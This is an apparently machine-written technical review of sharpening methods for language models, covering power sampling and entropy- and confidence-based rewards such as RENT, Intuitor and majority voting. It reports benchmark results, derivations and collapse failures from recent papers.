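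The rewriting takes a lot of compute because a random cut discards half the text on average. With N attempts per block, blocks of B tokens and a final length of T tokens, the program generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. On competition mathematics, where the average response had 679 tokens, this is 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or about 8.8 times as many. The multiplier grows with length, so it would be about 91 for a 7,000-token response unless the blocks also got longer.

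With ten attempts per block, the samples may not follow the power distribution, since the algorithm converges to it only as the number of attempts grows. This may help, because the low-temperature proposals almost never include an early stop. Even if very short responses dominated the exact distribution, the sampler would rarely find them, much as beam search misses the empty translation. In Karan and Du's mathematics experiment, responses averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 from the base model.

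### What each kind of sharpening gains

Karan and Du compared the methods on three models, with one response per question and α = 4. MATH500 has 500 competition problems, HumanEval has 164 programming tasks checked by unit tests, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They also included versions of the models tuned with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded correct answers to MATH training problems. Of the three tests, only MATH500 resembles the problems used in that tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model trained mainly for mathematics.

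| Test | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

Token sharpening alone produced 77% of power sampling's gain on MATH500, 75% on HumanEval and 68% on GPQA. Much of that probably comes from avoiding implausible tokens rather than choosing better arguments. The base model's scores come from plain sampling, which occasionally draws such tokens, and raising probabilities to the fourth power nearly eliminates them.

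The remaining quarter, which depends on looking ahead, is less certain. A single GPQA score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 3.6-point difference between the two kinds of sharpening could be chance. Zhou and colleagues reran the comparison eight times per question. For the same model on MATH500, they got 50.1% with plain sampling, 68.3% with low temperature and 73.1% with Karan and Du's power sampling, close to the original figures. On GPQA, however, low temperature scored 33.1% and power sampling 32.4%, and power sampling did no better than low temperature in four of the five models they tested.

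The split between the two gains also varies by model. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a newer base model, Zhou and colleagues measured 58.5% on MATH500 with plain sampling, 77.3% at low temperature and 79.5% with power sampling, so low temperature gave about 90% of the gain. Ji and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Math-7B improved only from 36.2% to 36.6% at low temperature, while Karan and Du's sampler reached 42.4%. On the much harder problems of the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 4.8% with plain sampling, 6.4% at low temperature and 9.5% with power sampling. Looking ahead may matter more on hard problems, but this test has only 30 problems.

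Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval for all three of Karan and Du's models. The margin was 4 to 6 points for the two Qwen models and almost 60 points for the small model Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The Phi margin reflects the training more than the sampling. The GRPO version of Phi scored 13.4%, below the 21.3% of the model it started from, so training on mathematics had damaged its programming.

Karan and Du also tested both methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another language model judges answers to everyday requests. Low temperature lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose base model, from 7.1% to 5.3%, while power sampling raised it to 8.6%. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, low temperature did slightly better, with 18.2% against 17.7% for power sampling. Sharpening can evidently help outside mathematics and code, but whether it works better on whole sequences or on each next token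 varies between models.

### Diversity

Sharpening should make samples more alike, and the usual measure of how much this hurts is pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Karan and Du's sampler beat GRPO at every k above 1. It also stayed ahead of the base model until their scores met at large k. In Azizi and colleagues' experiments, power sampling reached about 98% with 16 samples, while GRPO levelled off near 90% after seven or eight.

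GRPO responses also fell in a narrow band at the top of the base model's probability range, while power sampling responses were more spread out. GRPO therefore sharpened the model more than power sampling with α = 4 did, at least as Karan and Du's sampler implements it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of stronger sharpening.

Ji and colleagues compared sequence and token sharpening more directly. They drew eight responses to each of 100 MATH500 problems and measured how often final answers repeated. The duplicate rate was 58.3% for low temperature, 62.5% for their approximation to power sampling and 83.3% for GRPO. Part of the increase must come from accuracy, since correct answers to the same problem are identical. Sequence sharpening therefore seems to reduce diversity only slightly more than token sharpening does.

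Diversity matters most to people who draw many samples and take the majority answer. In tests by Ji and colleagues, majority voting with 16 samples per question scored 78.9% on MATH500, higher than either of the power samplers they ran and slightly higher than GRPO. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Yang, Sun and Ma that power sampling can put more probability on correct responses while making majority votes less accurate. For example, sharpening might raise the chance of a correct response from 60% to 95% on one question and lower it from 55% to 40% on another. The average chance would rise by 10 points, but if the second question had only one competing wrong answer, the majority would now choose it.

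### Cheaper ways to sharpen sequences

Papers from 2026 mostly keep the power distribution as the target and look for a faster way to sample from it. Ji and colleagues estimate the look-ahead factor, ζ, directly. At each step, their program takes the eight most probable candidates, writes eight trial continuations for each, and estimates ζ from the probabilities of those continuations. Dividing one noisy estimate by another introduces a bias, which they reduce with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction. Without it, scores fell by 4.3% on average. They report 0.22 minutes per MATH500 problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for Karan and Du's sampler.

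Azizi and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, generating 64 candidate responses in parallel at temperature 1/α. Each candidate's weight is the running product of the normalising sums described above. Every 64 tokens, the program checks whether a few candidates hold most of the weight. If they do, it replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones and resets the weights. At the end, it draws one candidate with probability proportional to its weight. Azizi and colleagues prove that, among proposals that ignore future tokens, a temperature of 1/α keeps the weights as stable as possible. They also raise α gradually from 1 over the first 100 tokens, so that early differences in confidence don't eliminate good candidates too soon. Without this ramp, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 76.2% to 74.0%, and without the copying step it fell to 72.6%.

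Zhou and colleagues keep Karan and Du's algorithm and change only where it cuts a solution before rewriting the rest. A random cut usually lands in the middle of a calculation, so the rewrite changes details but not the overall approach. They cut where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped, on the theory that such jumps mark choices between approaches. To test this, they rewrote solutions 16 times from each of several positions. After cuts at large jumps, 63% of the final answers were distinct, compared with 47% after cuts where entropy hardly rose.

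The table gives MATH500 accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as each method's paper reports it and as Zhou and colleagues measured it. They wrote their own versions of the middle two samplers.

| Method | Own paper | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Ji and colleagues (trial continuations) | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Azizi and colleagues (parallel candidates) | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues (cuts at entropy jumps) | 79.0 | 79.0 |

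In the rerun, all three newer samplers gained 5 to 6 points over the original. Cutting at entropy jumps also gave responses with higher probability under the base model, so moving closer to the power distribution still improved accuracy on this test. The advantage isn't general, since for Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, cutting at entropy jumps gained 0.7 points over cutting at random points, a difference that could be due to chance.

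The claims about speed are less well supported. Azizi and colleagues report that their method takes only 1.46 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 18.2 times for Karan and Du's. But it is fast only because a graphics processor can work on its 64 candidates simultaneously. A server whose processor is already busy with requests from many users lacks the spare capacity to do this. When Zhou and colleagues timed the samplers in their own software, generating parallel candidates took about as long as Karan and Du's method, and using trial continuations took nearly twice as long. All of them were roughly ten times slower than ordinary sampling.

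*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) instead changes the target by adding a bonus for responses in which the intermediate layers' predictions of the next token stay uncertain for longer. The paper reports a median gain of about 4 points over likelihood alone. By itself the bonus barely separates correct responses from wrong ones, so it mostly affects the choice between responses of similar probability.

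### When a larger α stops helping

Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best on MATH500, with fairly stable accuracy from 2 upwards. Ji and colleagues got their best results with 4 or 5 and worse ones with 8. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, explain why there should be a turning point. Let P be the probability that a sample from the power distribution is correct. Differentiating P with respect to α gives

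dP/dα = P(1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus the average log-probability of wrong ones, both under the base model and averaged over samples from the current power distribution. More sharpening helps exactly as long as correct responses are on average more probable. In the example of planning and guessing, P is 0.71 and δ is 0.46 nats at α = 1, so raising α by 0.1 adds about 0.9 percentage points.

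The gap δ changes with α because sharpening alters which responses dominate each average. For very large α, the sign of δ depends only on whether the most probable correct response is more probable than the most probable wrong one. A model can therefore benefit from moderate sharpening on a question but fail completely under strong sharpening, as the translation models with empty modes did.

Different questions therefore need different values of α. Xiao and colleagues took 20 MATH500 problems, tried α at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and drew 16 responses for each combination. The model solved one problem perfectly at α = 2, but reached its best accuracy on another only at α = 16. The best single value for all the problems was 2, and its accuracy was 13 points lower than choosing the best α for each problem. For α = 4, the gap was 17 points. These gaps are somewhat overstated, because the highest of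 five noisy scores for each problem is partly luck. With only 20 problems, the result is also weak evidence that 2 is better than 4 in general.

As a remedy, they propose adjusting α separately for each question. Nobody knows during use which responses are correct, so their program relies on agreement among the sampled answers instead, and raises α if the answers that agree also have higher log-probabilities. They report better accuracy than with a fixed α on mathematics, programming and science questions. This substitute fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer, because the agreement then leads the program to sharpen even more.

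Models that have already been through reinforcement learning gain less from sharpening. Ji and colleagues applied both kinds to a GRPO-trained version of DeepSeek-Math-7B. Low temperature lowered its MATH500 score from 49.2% to 41.2%, and their power sampler raised it by only one point. Azizi and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, which its developers had tuned for long reasoning. At low temperature, its HumanEval score fell from 46.8% to 40.8%. Azizi and colleagues suspect that sharpening from the first token cuts the reasoning short. When the sharpening increased gradually instead, the score rose to 50.6%.

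### Training a model towards the power distribution

A sampler adds its cost to every response. Training could pay that cost once, and the formula for preference tuning shows how. If the reward in that formula is the response's own log-probability under the base model, r(y) = ln p(y), and β is again the weight of the KL penalty, the ideal result is proportional to

p(y) × exp( ln p(y) / β ) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β).

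This is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 gives α = 4. Xiao and colleagues credit Tomihari and Sato (2026) with connecting power sampling to this kind of training.

The same reward can also lead to token sharpening. If each token is rewarded only for its own log-probability, with no credit for what follows, and the penalty applies separately at each prefix, the result is p(v | prefix)^(1 + 1/β), normalised at every step. This is low-temperature sampling. Sequence and token sharpening use the same per-token reward and penalty weight, and differ only in whether a token gets credit for later tokens. Training a model to sharpen tokens would be a waste of effort, since lowering the sampler's temperature gives the same result.

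In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang and colleagues (2025) call the general idea the sharpening mechanism. They treat self-improvement as training a model to produce, in one attempt, the responses to which it already assigns the highest probability. They analyse two methods: reinforcement learning with log-probability as the reward, and fine-tuning on the most probable of several sampled responses. The second method sharpens very quickly. In the two-token example, a single sample is ab 44% of the time, but the most probable of eight samples is ab 99% of the time.

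A developer could also generate responses with one of the samplers above and train on them with the ordinary token-by-token loss. Because these responses would come from the power distribution, the model would learn next-token probabilities that include the factor ζ. A token-by-token loss can therefore teach sequence sharpening if the training texts are sequence-sharpened.

The sampling papers do not do this; they leave the model unchanged. Xiao and colleagues come closest, in an extension that uses power sampling to generate the training responses for reinforcement learning. They choose α so that about half the responses to each question are correct, because the differences in reward that drive learning are largest there. The reward is still based on correctness, so power sampling changes which examples the model learns from but not the training objective.

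Training towards the power distribution requires calculating the reward from the original base model. If each round takes both its rewards and its reference point from the latest model instead, the powers multiply. Two rounds with α = 2 give p⁴, and ten rounds give p¹⁰²⁴, which puts nearly all the probability on the most probable response, whether or not it is good.

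## Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Rewarding a response for its log-probability under a fixed base model leads to the power distribution. In 2025 several research groups tried a more direct method, which computes the reward from the confidence of the model being trained. This method needs prompts but no correct answers, and it relies on the assumption that a capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. At first, it raised mathematics scores about as much as training on checked answers did. But every update also changes the model that supplies the reward, and a model can become more confident without being right more often.

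### Three signals that lower entropy

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares three signals, all computed on responses sampled from the model. In the formulas below, hₜ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at step t of a response y.

EM-FT, short for entropy minimisation by fine-tuning, differentiates the entropies directly and holds the sampled prefixes fixed:

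update = − Σ gradient of hₜ

The other two signals are rewards for the policy gradient:

EM-RL-sequence: R(y) = ln π(y | x) = Σ ln π(yₜ | prefix)

EM-RL-token: R(y) = − Σ hₜ

Each token the model draws lowers the sequence reward by that token's surprisal. It lowers the token reward by the entropy of the distribution it was drawn from, which is the average surprisal of all the tokens the model could have drawn. If the model draws a token with a surprisal of 12 nats from a distribution with an entropy of 1.5 nats, the sequence reward falls by 12 and the token reward by only 1.5.

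Despite its name, EM-RL-token is a sequence-level signal, because it credits each token with the entropies of the distributions that follow it. Only EM-FT is a token-level signal. It makes each next-token distribution more peaked without considering how the chosen token affects later distributions.

### Equal averages, different updates

By the chain rule for entropy, the two rewards have the same expected value, which is minus the entropy of the model's whole responses. It would be natural to conclude that they train the model in the same way, but they don't. Both the probabilities and the reward depend on the model's parameters, so differentiating the expected reward gives two terms:

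gradient of expected reward = average of R(y) × gradient of ln π(y | x) + average of the gradient of R(y)

Reinforcement-learning programs compute only the first term, because they treat the reward as a fixed number. For the sequence reward this makes no difference. Its second term is the average gradient of ln π(y | x), which equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. For the token reward, the second term is the average of − Σ gradient of hₜ, which is the EM-FT update. Since the left side is the same for both rewards,

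expected EM-RL-sequence update = expected EM-RL-token update + expected EM-FT update.

The identity follows from the gradients that Agarwal and colleagues list for their methods. Subtracting a baseline preserves it, but dividing the rewards by response length breaks it, as does rescaling them within each group of responses the way GRPO does.

Suppose a model gives a one-token answer, "Yes" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4. The entropy is 0.67 nats whichever answer the model samples, so EM-RL-token gives both the same reward and its expected gradient is zero. The sequence reward is −0.51 for "Yes" and −0.92 for "No", so training pushes the model towards "Yes". EM-FT pushes it towards "Yes" equally strongly.

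Suppose a second token follows, as in the earlier entropy example. After "Yes", its two options are equally likely, and after "No", they have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows how strongly each signal pushes the first token towards "Yes", measured as the expected gradient for the difference between the softmax scores of "Yes" and "No".

| Signal | "Yes" or "No" alone | With a second token |
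|---|---|---|
| EM-FT | +0.097 | +0.097 |
| EM-RL-token | 0 | −0.088 |
| EM-RL-sequence | +0.097 | +0.009 |

EM-FT favours "Yes" in both cases because "Yes" is already the more probable token. EM-RL-token favours "No" in the second case because the model is more confident about what comes after "No". This method steers the model towards prefixes after which it is confident, whether or not the tokens that lead there are probable. EM-RL-sequence combines the two effects, which nearly cancel here.

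### When the reward prefers a loop

This difference matters most when an improbable opening leads to very predictable text. Suppose we compare four responses. The first is ordinary text, with an entropy and a surprisal of 1.5 nats per token. The second starts with 15 tokens of gibberish, where the entropy is still 1.5 nats per token but the surprisal is 12, and then falls into a repetition loop where both are 0.02. The third enters the same loop after 15 ordinary tokens. The fourth stops immediately, which has a probability of one in a thousand.

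| Response | Tokens | Sequence reward | Token reward | Sequence reward per token | Token reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 100 | −150 | −150 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gibberish, then a loop | 100 | −181.7 | −24.2 | −1.82 | −0.24 |
| Ordinary opening, then a loop | 100 | −24.2 | −24.2 | −0.24 | −0.24 |
| Immediate stop | 1 | −6.9 | −1.5 | −6.9 | −1.5 |

The sequence reward penalizes the gibberish by 180 nats and the token reward by only 22.5, so the gibberish loop scores better than ordinary text only under the token reward. The loop would also score better under the sequence reward if its 15 opening tokens averaged less than 9.9 nats. The sequence reward gives no protection against a loop that starts from ordinary text, and a few repeats of a phrase are enough to send a base model into one.

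Both summed rewards favour short answers, and stopping immediately scores highest in the table. EM-RL-token gives an immediate stop −1.5 no matter how improbable it was, because that reward depends only on the entropy of the first distribution.

Dividing by length favours long loops instead. Even the per-token sequence reward is higher for the gibberish loop than for ordinary text once the loop reaches 122 tokens. Averaging can also favour very short answers if their tokens are predictable. A ten-token answer at 0.05 nats per token would have a better average than any response in the table.

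One limit on what the example shows about real training is that a reward can't reinforce a response that the program never samples. The gibberish opening has a probability of about one in 10⁷⁸. Even if any implausible tokens would work, and they had a combined probability of 3% at each step, 15 in a row would come up about once in 10²³ samples. Training could reach the loop only through intermediate steps that the program does sample, such as one odd token that makes the next few more predictable. Loops that start from ordinary text are therefore the more immediate danger.

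The other is that the rewards change as the model changes. If training lowered the surprisal of the gibberish tokens to 1 nat each, the sequence reward for that response would rise from −181.7 to −16.7, and the sequence reward would then reinforce it as well. But training could just as well lower the surprisal of ordinary text. At 0.2 nats per token, 100 tokens of ordinary text would have a reward of −20, higher than the −24.2 that both rewards now give the easily entered loop. Which happens first depends on what the model samples early in training, and can't be predicted from the formulas alone.

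### Early gains in mathematics

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and another 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming prompts. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests and two programming tests. RLOO is a policy gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt.

| Training | Uses correct answers | Mathematics | Programming |
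|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |

In mathematics, all three confidence signals came within four points of the best method trained on correct answers. The differences between the three are too small to rank them, because one of the five tests has only 30 problems. EM-FT used one response per prompt and about a thirteenth of the compute of the other methods, but it barely improved programming performance.

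Agarwal and colleagues used early stopping in the reinforcement-learning runs, keeping the model from the point where it did best on a validation set. Choosing that point normally requires some problems with known answers, so the method isn't entirely free of labels. A KL penalty with a weight β of 0.001 was too weak to counteract the reward. Because the scores come from the selected checkpoint, they give little evidence of how the model would perform after further training.

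The gains depended heavily on the model and the task. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on correct answers raised the mathematics average from 19.6 to 25.6, but none of the confidence signals raised it above 20.5. Agarwal and colleagues also tried a task in which the model reads statements by a person and predicts whether that person would agree with a new one. Accuracy started at 65.9% and ended between 66.0% and 66.3%. They conclude that confidence helps only where confident answers tend to be correct, and that on this task the model's confidence reflects general assumptions about people that don't fit the individual.

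Lowering the temperature may also give some of the gain without training. EM-FT pushes each next-token distribution towards its most probable token, as a lower temperature does. Karan and Du got 69.0% on MATH500 from the same base model by lowering the temperature, while the three confidence-trained models scored between 67.2% and 70.8%. Sampling and grading may have differed between the two papers, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

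In a separate experiment that gives a cleaner comparison, Agarwal and colleagues left the model unchanged and lowered the entropy as it generated each token, either by adjusting the token scores directly or by lowering the temperature until the entropy reached a target. Adjusting the scores raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's mathematics average from 40.5 to 42.0, and lowering the temperature raised it to 43.3. Any claim about confidence training therefore needs a low-temperature run of the original model as a baseline.

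### Averaging over length: RENT and Intuitor

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used the token reward divided by the length of the response, and called the method RENT. They applied it with GRPO to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, they compared it with rewards that carry little or no information about the answer, including one given only for using the required answer format and one decided by a coin toss. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over five tests, with the 2024 AIME problems also shown separately.

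| Reward | Average | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2 | 11.0 |
| Correct format | 52.8 | 15.6 |
| Coin toss | 52.8 | 15.6 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 55.5 | 20.0 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | 55.9 | 17.2 |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 57.7 | 27.0 |

The format reward or the coin-toss reward also produces about a third of RENT's gain. The remaining gain suggests that rewarding confidence also helps. RENT's lead over majority voting comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems, and the two methods are level on the other four tests.

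Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same questions, without using the answers, to see whether a model could adapt to a set of problems while taking the test. Only GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, had separate training and test questions. On GSM8K, RENT gained 11 points for the Mistral model but at most 1.1 points for the other five, and the format reward did slightly better for three of those five. Most of these models already scored above 85% on GSM8K, so they had little room to improve. Still, the large gains on the other tests may not carry over to new questions.

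Intuitor, which *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced, puts a different measure of confidence into GRPO. The measure, self-certainty, is the KL divergence from a uniform distribution U to the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the response:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ π(· | prefix)), for a response of T tokens

Because U comes first, every token in the vocabulary counts equally, and the unlikely ones dominate the sum. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. One distribution gives two tokens a probability of about 0.5 each and the other two one in a million each. Another gives one token 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. The second distribution is more confident as measured by entropy, which is 0.17 nats against 0.69 for the first. But the first has higher self-certainty, 5.87 against 2.08, even though it is nearly a coin toss between two tokens.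 Self-certainty therefore mainly measures how strongly the model rules out unlikely tokens, and only slightly measures whether it has decided between the likely ones.

### One prompt and ten steps

In the smallest experiment of this kind, *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied a length-averaged version of EM-FT to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single prompt, a word problem about wind pressure on a sail. After ten update steps, the model's average score on six tests of mathematics, logic and programming had risen from 29.2 to 51.1, level with the best of the seven models trained with reinforcement learning that the paper listed.

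A single word problem can't teach a model competition mathematics, let alone programming. The training must have made the model use abilities it already had, or present its answers in a form that the tests accept. Gao and colleagues similarly describe entropy minimisation as a way to shape the model's distribution rather than to learn.

The figure of 51.1 is a peak result. With identical settings, average mathematics scores could differ by a factor of two between random seeds. After about step 10 the scores fell, while the entropy kept falling as well. The prompt also wasn't chosen blindly. Gao and colleagues looked for problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, which they could identify only by checking its answers. (The listed answer to the sail problem, 12.8 miles per hour, is slightly wrong, since the formula gives 12.7.)

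Other models gained much less or got worse. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.0 to 33.1 on the six tests, although its MATH500 score fell from 49.0 to 42.6. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 50.3 to 49.8. A model already trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers fell from 49.3 to 44.5, perhaps because the extra sharpening went too far. This fits the finding that power sampling helps little on models that reinforcement learning has already sharpened.

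### How much of the gain is formatting

Mathematics tests usually require the final answer in a marked box, and base models often forget the box or keep writing until they reach the length limit. A training signal that makes them box the answer and stop raises their scores even if their reasoning stays the same. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated better formatting from better reasoning by counting right answers regardless of format. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, on its own confidence and sorted its responses to the MATH500 problems.

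| Update steps | Right answers in the right format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its counts add up to 261.) In the first 20 steps, the score rose by 28 problems while the number of right answers fell by two, so the whole improvement came from formatting. By step 40, the format was nearly perfect, but the model solved 30 fewer problems than at the start.

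Zhang and colleagues compare Qwen3-1.7B's answers to a polynomial division problem before and during training. Before training, the model found the right remainder, then used the rest of its 3,072 tokens discussing whether to write the answer in another form, and never boxed it. After 40 steps with the token-entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, its solution was still brief, but it made a mistake collecting terms and boxed the wrong answer without checking it.

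Words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" became rarer during training. With the self-certainty reward, their share of Qwen3-1.7B's words fell from 5.4% to 3.4% in 80 steps. These words tend to occur where the next-token entropy is high, because they introduce another line of reasoning. A reward for low entropy therefore discourages them whether or not that reasoning is useful.

With the token-entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% in 80 steps. Its score on the 2025 AIME problems first rose from 50.0% to 61.5%, then fell to 30.8%. The length limit was 3,072 tokens for MATH500 and 20,480 for AIME. Shorter reasoning probably helped the model finish within the limit on MATH500 but removed checks it needed on AIME.

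Formatting can't explain all of RENT's gains, since Prabhudesai and colleagues found that RENT beat the format reward on MATH500 for all six of their models, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. But they trained those models on the MATH500 questions themselves, while Zhang and colleagues used a separate set of 7,500 questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B with the self-certainty reward, its MATH500 score fell from 63.6% to 49.6% in 80 steps. The two papers also used different model sizes, rewards and settings, so the choice of training questions may not be the only reason their results differ.

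### The spurious-rewards objection

Most of the large gains come from Qwen models, which also improve with rewards that carry no information about the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and even Qwen's improvement largely vanished on the 2025 AIME problems. If random rewards can produce about three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, a similar gain from a confidence reward is weak evidence that confidence indicates correctness.

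If a random reward doesn't depend on the response, the average update is the average reward times the average gradient of ln π(y | x). That gradient averages to zero, so any systematic change must come from another part of the training procedure. One possible source is clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability, often to 20% of its previous value. A token at 0.05 reaches that limit at 0.06, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it, so clipping can favour tokens that are already probable.

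*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. If so, training with random rewards is partly unintended confidence training. The paper also warns that a model can reach low entropy on a poor solution, so low entropy cannot replace a reward that reflects correctness.

Another explanation is that the models had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch a model that has seen the problems from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, other researchers think the effect of clipping is too small to matter. They attribute the gains to the strength of the models, since they also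 found gains outside the Qwen family. The review considers the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping rules and models.

A more recent experiment suggests that this isn't peculiar to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards. Each prompt contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. The result was very different when the prompts contained only random tokens. The paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because the prompts contained no real problems, the training can't have worked by rehearsing remembered solutions to them. It more likely strengthened a general way of responding to mathematical instructions.

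Developers should therefore require a confidence reward to beat both a random reward and a format reward after the same number of steps. The tests should be newer than the model, and at least one model should come from another family. Of the experiments above, RENT comes closest to this standard. On the one model tested with both controls, they accounted for about a third of the gain.

### Collapse after early gains

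Every confidence reward discussed so far can keep rising after accuracy has started to fall. Zhang and colleagues compared three length-averaged rewards, based on self-certainty, next-token entropy and the log-probability of the response. For most base models, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then declined. In some runs training collapsed, with very large gradients and a sudden drop in response length. Qwen2.5-3B collapsed within 20 steps with the log-probability reward and within 40 with the token-entropy reward.

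They argue that the three rewards are partly equivalent because each lowers entropy. This is true of the quantities being maximised, but the policy gradient leaves out a different part of the derivative for each reward, so the results differ. After 80 steps, Qwen3-4B scored 52.2% on MATH500 with self-certainty, 57.9% with log-probability and 78.8% with token entropy. The only model they tested that had specialised mathematical training, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, was still above its starting score after 80 steps under each of the three rewards.

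In majority voting, the program samples several responses to a prompt, takes the most common final answer as correct, and rewards the responses that agree with it. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward makes the model collapse towards its single most probable answer, whether or not that answer is right. For example, if a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another, training would move its accuracy to 100% on the first and 0% on the second, leaving the average at 50%.

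Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this reward, using 32 responses per prompt. On two of their three training sets, accuracy on new problems was about as high as with training on correct answers, although on one of these it collapsed with longer training. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. The reward jumped when accuracy fell, because responses that all give the answer 1 agree with each other. The model can't recover from this, because when all responses to a prompt agree, they get the same reward, and the update is zero after the baseline is subtracted.

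This model's output had higher surprisal than human text, and its tokens were close to random. A reward on the entropy or log-probability of the whole response would have penalised them, but majority voting scores only the final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a less visible case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B still wrote sensible reasoning and reached the right result, such as 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then put 0 in the answer box every time. Comparing its boxed answers with a few known answers would have caught this failure immediately, but checking the text alone would probably have missed it.

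Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- Stopping early worked with a labelled validation set of only 1% of the DAPO problems, and the best moment was nearly the same on every test.
- Taking the majority answers once from the original model, and then leaving them fixed, kept training stable and gave similar accuracy.
- Training on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse for three passes through the data, even when they picked the problems by how often the responses agreed.

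The second remedy is the most informative because it removes only the feedback between the model and its reward. Since accuracy barely fell, constantly updating the reward seems to have added instability with little benefit. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also reports that majority-vote training declined sharply on three Qwen models, and it kept training stable by including rephrased questions. An answer that depends on a question's wording is less likely to be rewarded when answers are compared across phrasings.

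### Confidence in the question and in the answer

Confidence rewards are based on the assumption that the more confident of two responses is more likely to be right. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on five newer models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families. Using AIME and GPQA questions, they checked whether each of four confidence measures identifies the questions that a model usually gets right, and whether it identifies the right responses among several to the same question.

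All four measures did better on the first task than on the second for every model. The score on the second task is the probability that a randomly chosen right response has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means that wrong responses tend to have higher confidence. All four measures scored close to chance for GPT-OSS-20B. Negative entropy, which RENT rewards, scored near or below chance for both Qwen3 models and the larger Gemma model.

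This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, because GRPO and RLOO compare responses to the same prompt and subtract their average reward. The subtraction removes the information that confidence carries about the question's difficulty, leaving only the weaker signal from differences between responses. EM-FT doesn't compare responses, but it sharpens the model's answers to hard questions as well as easy ones. A developer can measure the within-question score before training by sampling a few dozen responses per question on a set of questions with known answers. If the score is near 0.5, there is little reason to expect a confidence reward to improve reasoning.

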